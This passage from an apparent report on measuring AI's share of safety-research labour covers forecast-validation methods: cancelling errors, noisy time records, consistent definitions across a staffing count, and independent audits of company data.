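The same thing can happen within a task. Suppose a forecaster expects people to review transcripts for 6,000 hours, and the records agree:

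| | Transcripts | Hours per transcript | Human share | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 4,000 | 3 | 50% | 6,000 |
| Records | 6,000 | 4 | 25% | 6,000 |

Every input to the forecast was wrong, but the errors canceled. If the number of transcripts stops growing while AI continues to take over the work, next year's forecast will be much too high. Hours per transcript are also hard to observe once AI does most of the reading, but the employer could time people reviewing a small random sample without AI.

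Time records from a few people may be too noisy to show modest changes. If 30 researchers record an average of 15 hours a week on a task, with a standard deviation of 10 hours, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.6 hours on either side of the average, so a 10% fall, or 1.5 hours, would be impossible to distinguish from chance. Having the same people keep records in both years would help, because some of the variation comes from lasting differences between their jobs. But the employer also has to count the hours of anyone who leaves or joins, or the records will leave out the staffing changes that the forecast is about.

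The records should cover every research line on the original list, including those that have ended, and any that have appeared since. They should also show whether each person is new to the field, came from a product team or moved from another safety problem.

Definitions also have to stay the same between a forecast and the count used to test it. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he counted 604. The model may have underestimated growth, but he had also added organizations to the list. A fair test would count only the 2025 staff of organizations that met his 2022 criteria, using the same method to estimate their size.

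A company that keeps its own records may have reasons to overstate its automation or the size of its safety staff. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access to its internal data, partly so that they can verify measures such as the automation index. The evaluators could check a sample of time records against completed work and publish hours by task without revealing the research.
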